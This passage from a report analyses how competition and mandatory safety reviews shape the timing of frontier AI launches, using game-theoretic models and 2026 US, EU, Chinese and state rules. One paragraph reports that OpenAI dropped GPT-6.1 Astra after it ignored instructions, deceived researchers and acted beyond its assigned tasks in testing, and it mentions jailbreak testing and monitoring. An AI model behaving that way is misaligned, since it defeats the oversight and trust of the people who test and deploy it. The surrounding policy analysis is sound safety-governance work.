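# Strategic timing of frontier AI launches under mandatory safety review

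## What does a developer decide when it sets a launch date?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before launching one, a developer trains it, tests it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and fixes what it can. Some governments also require the developer to give a reviewer a report or the model itself. All of this takes time, and close competitors are going through the same steps. Researchers study how long a developer keeps testing when a competitor may launch first, and how a mandatory safety review changes that. They mostly use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

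OpenAI made two such decisions largely in public in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a coming model called Astra, and that it would test more and slow the model's development before any release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In both cases OpenAI was applying its own standards, and no authority had ordered it to wait.

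### The stages of a launch

Developers train a model first, and they usually keep adjusting it while they test it. Testing begins with automated evaluations, which are sets of tasks that indicate whether the model has reached a dangerous level of skill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, adds red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and assessments by outsiders. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model. The results go into a model report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

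The developer chooses when to stop training, when to stop testing and when to file for review. A reviewer, if there is one, controls the period after filing. Once that period ends, the developer chooses the launch date and can still hold the model back. Developers normally test a model again after each round of repairs. If a rule bars changes to the model after filing, the developer must finish the last repair by then, so its choice of filing date also determines how good the launched model will be.

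Launches also come in stages, though most models of launch timing give each developer a single date. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations, gave a small group of testers its strongest cybersecurity abilities, and promised paying ChatGPT customers access "in the coming days". Equal access tends to help attackers more than defenders, because a defender must build and test a patch while an attacker needs only a working exploit. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a simulated lab that can give defenders a head start does so in 80 to 95 percent of cases, though the inputs to those cases came partly from the judgement of language models. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* finds that withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be the best policy,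 and that a model of greater value to the public can justify a shorter head start.

### What a week of delay costs, and what it buys

Economists usually express the cost of waiting as a discount rate, the percentage by which money loses value for each year it is delayed. At 10 percent a year, a one-week delay reduces the value by about 0.2 percent, which is a small part of what a developer loses by delaying a frontier model.

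*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. Once a frontier model has found its customers, its share of revenue falls by about 7 percent a week and halves within twelve weeks. Newer models from other companies take four fifths of the lost share. Because this decline comes from better competitors and not from any deterioration in the model itself, a finished model awaiting launch loses value about as fast as one already on sale.

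By a rough calculation from these figures, holding back a finished model for a week would cost about 7 percent of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size. But spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, or about 5 percent a week, and growth at that pace would cut the loss to about 2 percent. Even the lower figure is ten times the loss from discounting. These estimates may not hold everywhere, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and large firms with negotiated contracts do not buy there. The pace at which a model loses share also varies by use. A frontier model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks, half its share of role-play in seven months, and none of its share of translation.

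One benefit of waiting another week is a better commercial product. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) assumes that a model improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A developer without rivals should then keep working until the percentage that another week adds to the product's value falls below the weekly discount rate. If that rate is 2 to 7 percent rather than 0.2 percent, the developer should stop much sooner, leaving safety aside.

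Testing also provides information, and better tests provide more of it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume that a model is unsafe with probability λ and that testing detects an unsafe model with probability β. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ). If the initial risk is 20 percent, a clean result lowers it to 11 percent when the tests catch half of all unsafe models, and to about 2 percent when they catch 90 percent. A developer may therefore learn less from several weeks of poor tests than from fewer weeks of good ones.

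Information has value only if the developer acts on it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company dropped the model after it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal testing. OpenAI repaired GPT-6 Astra instead, training it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and adding monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. It also ran internal and external attempts to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its restrictions) and found it much harder to break than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

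### Two developers, one decision

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has no rival. When there is one, the value of a launch date also depends on when the rival launches. Choi and colleagues simplify the problem to two periods and two companies, each of which either launches now or tests first and launches later. The table applies their formulas to illustrative numbers.

| | B launches now | B tests first |
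|---|---|---|
| **A launches now** | A 35, B 35 | A 50, B 20 |
| **A tests first** | A 20, B 50 | A 40, B 40 |

There is a one in five chance that both models have the same serious flaw, which testing would certainly find. A sound model earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, and two companies that launch together split the market. A flawed launch costs 450 in liability, which the companies also split if both launch. A company that launches first with a sound model keeps 75 percent of the market after the other arrives. If both companies test, each has an 80 percent chance of earning 50, for an expected payoff of 40. If one launches without testing while the other tests, it has an 80 percent chance of earning 100 and then 75, and a 20 percent chance of paying 450, for an expected payoff of 50.

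Both companies would do better if both tested than if both launched now, but each earns more by launching, whatever the other does. If B tests, A earns 50 by launching and 40 by testing. If B launches, A earns 35 by launching and 20 by testing. B faces the same figures, so both launch now. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Industry leaders have described a similar situation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with that exchange.

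The table covers only the two companies. Suppose a flawed launch does 1,000 of damage and the developers pay 450 of it. The other 550 is an externality, an effect on people outside the decision. Externalities can also be good, as when customers get more from a model than they pay for it. Choi and colleagues show that a company without rivals picks the socially best date when the ratio of unpaid harm to liability equals the ratio of uncaptured benefit to profit. Even if a government sets liability at that level, competition can still push the date away from the best one.

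The example depends on first-mover advantage, the extra market share that the first company to launch (the leader) keeps after the later one (the follower) arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this advantage: users' corrections improve the model, a better model speeds up work on its successor, and customers find it costly to switch. The OpenRouter data support this only in part. A new frontier model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching the marketplace, so a single product's lead seems easy to lose. But when a release puts a company ahead of its rivals, the extra revenue persists through its later models, with no measurable decay within a year. Where the advantage is large, each developer is tempted to launch just before the other, which economists call a preemption game.

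Launching second can instead be better, because a developer can learn from its rival's launch. In the same example, if testing catches the flaw only half the time and the leader keeps 55 percent of the market rather than 75, a lone leader expects 34 and its follower 36, since the follower sees whether the leader's model fails and stays out if it does. If both wait, they expect only about 6 each, because neither has learned much. Each would therefore like the other to go first, but both do worse if neither does. This is a war of attrition, in which players hold out for a rival to move even though waiting leaves them worse off.

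### From safety levels to dates

Early work on AI races did not model launch dates. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success; at e = 1, the team minds it as much as a disaster.

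When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, safety settles at one half, and so does the chance of disaster. That chance rises to two thirds if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With five teams that know nobody's capability, it is 80 percent.

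This model captures the temptation to cut corners, but it doesn't include time, so a waiting period would have nothing to act on. Fudenberg and Koh call it a static race, which leaves out what rivals can observe of each other. Some newer work keeps the choice between speed and safety and adds market structure. One example is the study by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026). Other models make the date itself the choice. Developers choose a release day in Qi's model and a period in which to deploy in the model by Choi and colleagues. These models borrow from games much older than frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh trace the war of attrition to a 1974 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith, and a standard preemption game dates from 1985.

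In *Racing to Ruin*, the date a company chooses is when it stops advancing its technology, and the danger comes from building the technology rather than selling it. A review tied to launches would come too late to address that danger. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models inside the company also grows riskier as they become more capable.

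### What "review" can mean

Mandatory safety review can take at least four forms, which affect the launch date differently. Under a reporting duty, the developer tells an authority what it tested and what it found, and may launch as soon as it has done so. A waiting period adds a fixed number of days between filing and launch, whatever the reviewer finds. In a pass-or-fail review, the developer may not launch until the model meets a standard, so the length of the wait depends partly on how well the developer prepared. If the authority instead has the power to block a launch, the launch goes ahead unless the authority steps in, and the developer has to guess how likely that is.

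Real rules mix these, and one can turn into another. Qi points out that a standard may work in practice as a delay if regulators cannot define it precisely.

Arguments about review also tend to confuse testing time before filing, time between filing and launch, and the safety of the released model. Suppose a developer plans to test for twelve weeks after training and then launch, but a new rule freezes the model at filing and imposes a four-week wait before launch. The developer can test for the full twelve weeks and launch in week sixteen, or it can keep its launch date by filing in week eight and release a model with four weeks' less testing. The time between filing and launch increases by four weeks in both cases, so someone who looks only at that figure would wrongly conclude that both choices add the same amount of caution.

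Longer testing also doesn't guarantee a safer launch. The tests may be weak, or the developer may launch despite the results. Safety can also improve while a model is frozen, if the developer uses the wait to strengthen monitoring or restrict access. The question about any review is therefore how it changes the filing date. A developer that expects review may test longer before it files and launch a safer model. It may also file early to protect its place in the market, or launch in a country that doesn't require a wait.

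## Which safety reviews can delay or stop a launch at the end of 2026?

No US law requires a developer to get permission before launching a frontier model. The federal government asks for early access to the most capable models, and California makes developers publish a report. The European Union also asks for reports. It doesn't license models, but it can have a model taken off its market. China requires approval, though its rules cover services for the public and its reviews mostly check for forbidden content. Members of Congress have proposed stronger reviews in several bills, but none has become law.

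### Early access for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It plans a review for one danger, models that are good at hacking. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of that ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency is responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and can then give the government access.

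The government's access lasts "up to 30 days" and comes before release to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A developer that follows the whole sequence releases the model to everyone else only after the partners' stage. The order sets no length for that stage, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

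The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government five days stays within the order. The period counts back from the developer's planned release, so the developer in effect decides when it starts. Nothing in the order freezes the model in the meantime or lets an agency refuse a release. Its section on frontier models ends with a statement that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

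An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. If each week of delay costs a finished model 2 to 7 percent of its lifetime revenue, as the OpenRouter sales data suggest, a 14-day delay costs 4 to 14 percent, 30 days 8 to 27 percent, and 90 days 23 to 61 percent. The loss is smaller when the developer would have spent part of that time testing anyway, because the government's access then delays the launch by less than the full period.

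The administration finished the framework in August. An official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but gave no details of the contents. Many details were still confidential four days later, when Tucker (2026) described the process in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether participating companies have accepted a minimum period or a freeze, or whether one company learns when another has handed over a model, which would give it a good clue to its rival's launch date.

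A voluntary review can work like a compulsory one if companies fear the consequences of refusing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) takes roughly this view, remarking in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That may describe how companies behave, but under the order a developer could launch without waiting and break no rule.

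### The September accord

On 29 September the White House presented another executive order together with an industry accord. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data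 centre expansion*).

The accord had no official deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is the end of December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

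These commitments concern how a company is run, and none of the published steps requires a company to finish an audit before a launch. A company could release a model the day before its auditor reports a serious weakness. The accord mentions that it may later make sense to put the steps into law.

### Proposals in Congress

The bills differ most in whether a launch can go ahead by default. Some would let the developer release a model unless the government intervenes, while others would require the developer to satisfy a reviewer first.

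The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began in the first group. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks before or when it deploys the model. A significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), requires a new report. The bill contains no freeze or waiting period.

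The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private reviewer licensed by the government. The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, take in more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether a company's safety practices keep risk acceptable, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risks. It would report at least every six months, on a schedule it chooses, so a company could launch a model between reports. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier.

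Under the July version, the government could stop a launch only in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the longer order only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. By the same rough estimate as before, a 45-day suspension of a finished model would cost 12 to 37 percent of its lifetime revenue, so even a preliminary order would be a serious penalty for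 launching too early.

Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills before Congress in December because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

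The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against models that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, with a right of appeal to a federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how strong the power should be (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan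 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, would require a court decision before the government could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the process. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The FRONTIER Act allows a suspension before the hearing, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a developer launch while the court was still considering the case.

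Critics also objected to the bill's rules for evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider how leaving a model on sale could harm the public. Calvin also thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

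One reason to involve a court is that a government that can suspend a product on its own finding can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim traces the draft to Anthropic's troubles with the executive branch. But a court that takes months to decide can do little about a danger that is present on launch day. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act immediately but makes its orders expire.

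Two newer proposals would require review before launch. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a minimum on which states could build.

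The SAFE AI Act would also cover decisions made long before a launch. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. This is the only proposal here that addresses the danger in *Racing to Ruin*, where the harm comes from building the technology. But most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, while OpenAI launched both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months in 2026.

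### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the template for the other state laws. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time it launches a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. These larger developers must also publish and follow a general safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

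The law leaves the main decisions to the developer, which chooses the tests, how long they last and how much risk to accept. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Trust but Verify* as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. This has little effect on launch timing, because a developer can publish its report and its model at the same time. A company must carry out any test it promises in its framework, though it writes the framework itself.

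The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. None of the three states requires a developer to wait for a regulator's response before releasing a model.

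### The European Union

Developers' obligations under the EU's AI Act begin during development. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model months before its launch. The developer must test the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft, but no official has to approve the result.

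A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among those that signed it, while Meta refused but must still follow the Act. By the time a signatory places a model on the EU market, it must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's remaining risk is acceptable. Independent outside evaluators are generally expected to take part in the testing. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter one at once. The AI Office may therefore receive the evidence on launch day or later, which leaves it little chance to step in before customers have the model.

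The European Commission's main power over a model applies after launch. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, working through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. A developer planning a European launch therefore faces some chance of having to pull the product after customers have begun to rely on it, rather than a wait of known length. Careful testing and launching elsewhere first both lower that chance.

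### China's filing system

China has required a security assessment since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. The rule covers services that are open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The company tests its own service, writes up the results and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service. The national office then makes the final decision and publishes a list of registered services.

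Under a technical standard of February 2024, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Most of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

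The measures set no deadline for the regulator, and practitioners commonly estimate that a review takes three to six months. The company must separately file the algorithm behind a service within ten working days after the service starts, and the regulator has 30 working days to process that filing. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total passed 600 in late 2025. The regulator doesn't publish its refusals, so nobody outside can calculate how often companies fail.

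The best evidence on timing comes from the first approvals. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited access to a group of users for more than five months. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, as soon as it had approval, and rivals such as Zhipu and SenseTime opened theirs the same day. The regulator had in effect chosen a common launch date, so no company in that group gained a head start with the general public by finishing earlier. The effect on newer models is harder to determine because the published lists usually name a service or model family without a version number, so they don't show whether companies hold back each new version. The measures also exempt research and services that aren't open to the mainland public, so a developer can sell abroad while its application is pending.

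### Which reviews are mandatory

The table sorts the regimes by the form of review they come closest to. Some combine two forms.

| Regime | What the developer provides | Timing | Who can stop a launch | Kind of review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nobody | Waiting period | Voluntary |
| US industry accord | Access for auditors | Not linked to launches | Nobody | None of the four | Voluntary |
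| California SB 53 | Public report | By launch | Nobody | Reporting duty | Mandatory |
| New York and Illinois laws | Similar to California | By launch | Nobody | Reporting duty | Passed; New York's starts in 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice, then a model report | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; report by launch | European Commission | Reporting duty with power to block | Act mandatory, code voluntary |
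| China's filing system | Self-assessment and the service itself | No fixed limit, often months | Internet regulator | Pass-or-fail | Mandatory for public services |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Public report; access for verifiers | Report by launch | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Reporting duty with power to block | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | Access for evaluators | No fixed wait | Federal court | Power to block | Draft |
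| MONITOR Act | Evidence for a licence | Before release | Licensing authority | Pass-or-fail | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Access for government evaluators | Before internal use or release | Commerce secretary | Pass-or-fail with power to block | Draft |

The mandatory rules for frontier models are the reporting duties in California and the EU, the EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model, and China's approval requirement for public services. No published rule in force freezes a model between filing and launch. The only pre-release period with a set number of days is the American one, which lasts at most 30 days and which developers can decline.

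## When does a rival's threat bring a launch forward?

Most current rules let the developer choose the launch date, so the strongest outside pressure on that choice usually comes from competitors. In a preemption game, this pressure makes one company launch early even though both would gain by waiting. How early it launches depends on how much it gains by launching first, how long that gain lasts, how close the rival is, and what each company can see of the other's progress.

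### The basic preemption game

Most later work adapts the game in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Two identical companies can each adopt a new technology once, at a date of their choice. They have a reason to wait because the cost of adopting falls over time, but also a reason to hurry because a company earns more while it is the only one with the technology. Each company sees immediately when the other adopts.

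Once the leader has adopted, the follower has nobody left to race, so it waits until date T, when another day's delay would lose it more profit than it would save on the price of adopting. A leader that adopts at an earlier date t pays the high early cost and earns high profits from t to T, then lower, shared profits after T. The follower pays the lower cost but earns only the shared profits after T.

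Very early on, adopting is so expensive that each company would rather follow, but later each would rather lead. Leading and following are equally profitable at some date in between, when the profits from being alone until T just cover the extra cost of adopting early. If a company planned to lead after that date, its rival would do better by adopting a day sooner than by following, and the first company would then want to adopt a day sooner still. This undercutting stops at the date of equal profit, since neither company wants to lead before then. One company adopts on that date and the other at T. Both earn the same total profit, so the race eliminates the advantage of leading.

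*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives a numerical example with two companies. A company earns 440 per period while it is the only adopter and 300 once both have adopted. The cost of adopting starts at 20,000 and falls by about a fifth each period. By the paper's formulas, a company that was sure of going first would adopt at date 11.4 and earn 611 in total, and its rival would follow at 13.0 and earn 577. The threat of preemption brings the first adoption forward to 10.1, which reduces the leader's total to 577 as well.

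Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is a second equilibrium in which both companies adopt late and at the same time. It can arise when the companies already earn money from an older product, as AI developers do. Each then holds back because an early move would lead its rival to respond quickly.

### Qi's version for AI models

Qi replaces the falling cost with rising quality. In the worked example, a model's quality after development time t is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), so it starts at 0 and approaches a ceiling of 1. Each unit of development time closes 63 percent of the remaining gap. Customers value a model at its quality, and money loses value at a rate of 10 percent per unit of time. The developer that launches first gets 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. A developer's payoff is therefore its market share times e^(−0.1t)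 × (1 − e^(−t)).

For a developer with no rival, the gain from waiting falls to the discount rate when e^t = 11, or t = 2.40. The model's quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715 after discounting.

A follower has nobody left to race either, so it also launches at t = 2.40 and earns 30 percent of 0.715, or about 0.215. The leader can earn the same amount by launching as early as t = 0.38, when the model's quality is only 0.32. The table shows each developer's payoff for several first-launch dates.

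| First launch | Quality at that date | Leader earns | Follower earns by waiting until 2.40 | Each earns if both launch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.124 | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.400 | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.215 | 0.358 |

If both developers waited until 2.40, each would earn 0.358, two thirds more than it earns in the race. But either could then earn about 0.501 by launching slightly sooner, so neither can count on the other to wait.

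The date of the first launch depends heavily on the leader's market share. The two payoffs become equal at about 0.72 if the leader gets 60 percent of the market, and at about 0.20 if it gets 80 percent. Even a 55 percent share brings the first launch forward to 1.05, less than half the time a lone developer would take.

These effects are far larger than in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's example, where the race brought the first adoption forward only from 11.4 to 10.1. One reason is that their leader earns extra only until the follower arrives, while Qi's leader permanently keeps 70 percent of the market, even after the follower launches a model of almost three times the quality. That is hard to reconcile with how fast models lose share on OpenRouter, though companies that pull ahead there do keep earning extra revenue through their later models. Qi's example probably exaggerates how much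 a rival brings a launch forward where customers switch easily, and is more accurate where they don't.

A developer can also wait longer to launch if its rival is slower. If the rival's model improves at half the speed, the rival would rather follow than lead until date 0.62, so the faster developer can wait until just before then and launch at a quality of 0.46 instead of 0.32. Qi concludes instead that a gap in speed makes the faster developer launch sooner, but the formula behind this compares the faster developer's payoff from leading with the slower developer's payoff from following, which is not a choice either developer faces.

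### One early launch and one late launch

The game produces one launch at 0.38 and another at 2.40, and nothing determines which developer goes first. Qi, however, claims that both developers launch at 0.38. If they did, they would split the market and earn 0.153 each, and the table shows that either could raise its payoff to 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. The claim also contradicts Qi's own first result, that no equilibrium has both developers launching together before 2.40.

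This changes the harm as well as the launch dates. Qi counts a harm for each release and assumes that the harm shrinks as quality rises. With one unfinished model on the market instead of two, the total harm is roughly half of what Qi's version implies.

It also removes the basis for Qi's prediction that frontier launches should cluster. A game with two developers predicts a long gap between their launches, so a cluster would count against that model, though Qi cites the launches of November 2025 as striking confirmation.

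Preemption can produce clusters when there are at least three companies. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler add a third company to the same example and assume that each earns 150 per period once all three have adopted. After the first adoption, the other two race for second place, which moves the second adoption forward from 13.0 to about 11.0. A company that adopted before 11.0 would have the market to itself only briefly, so paying more to adopt that early isn't worthwhile. The first two companies adopt together at 11.0, and the third waits until 15.9.

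Companies cluster in this way when being alone in the market is worth little more than sharing it with one other company. A cluster of AI launches might therefore mean that the reward for being alone at the front is small, whereas Qi takes it as a sign of a strong first-mover advantage. Clusters could also have other causes, such as companies learning from each other's launches, so launch dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

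### When developers can't see each other's progress

The developers in these games know exactly how much progress their rival has made, but in practice a company can keep an unreleased model secret for months. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies companies that improve an invention in secret and must decide when to patent it. Improvements come at random times and vary in size. A company knows its own progress, but all it knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't filed yet.

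Each company files once its invention is good enough, and its standard for "good enough" falls over time. At the start, a company can assume that its rival has achieved little, so it can wait for a better invention. Later, the rival has probably made more progress and may need only one more improvement to file. The company is then more worried about losing the race, so it is willing to file a less valuable invention.

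If both companies can see each other's progress, the standard for filing is low from the start, because each can see that the other is close and knows that the other is thinking the same way. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under some technical conditions, the race then ends sooner on average than when progress is secret. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies a related game in which a company doesn't know whether it has a rival, and also finds that private information tends to protect some of the profit that a race would otherwise destroy.

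A safety review could speed up launches if it leaks information, because a developer that learned of a rival's filing would have reason to hurry its own. A reviewer would avoid this problem by keeping filings secret until launch.

However, secrecy makes it harder for developers to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game in which two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is high enough, each company will hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. But if new abilities become visible only after a lag, a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint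 harder to sustain.

The two results differ because the companies fear different things. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, the first company to file takes a prize and ends the contest, so a company that sees its rival close to filing wants to file at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, nobody wins by finishing, and a disaster hurts both companies. Openness about unreleased models would help developers that already have a reason to hold back, but would speed up those that care mainly about launching first.

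### Secret test results

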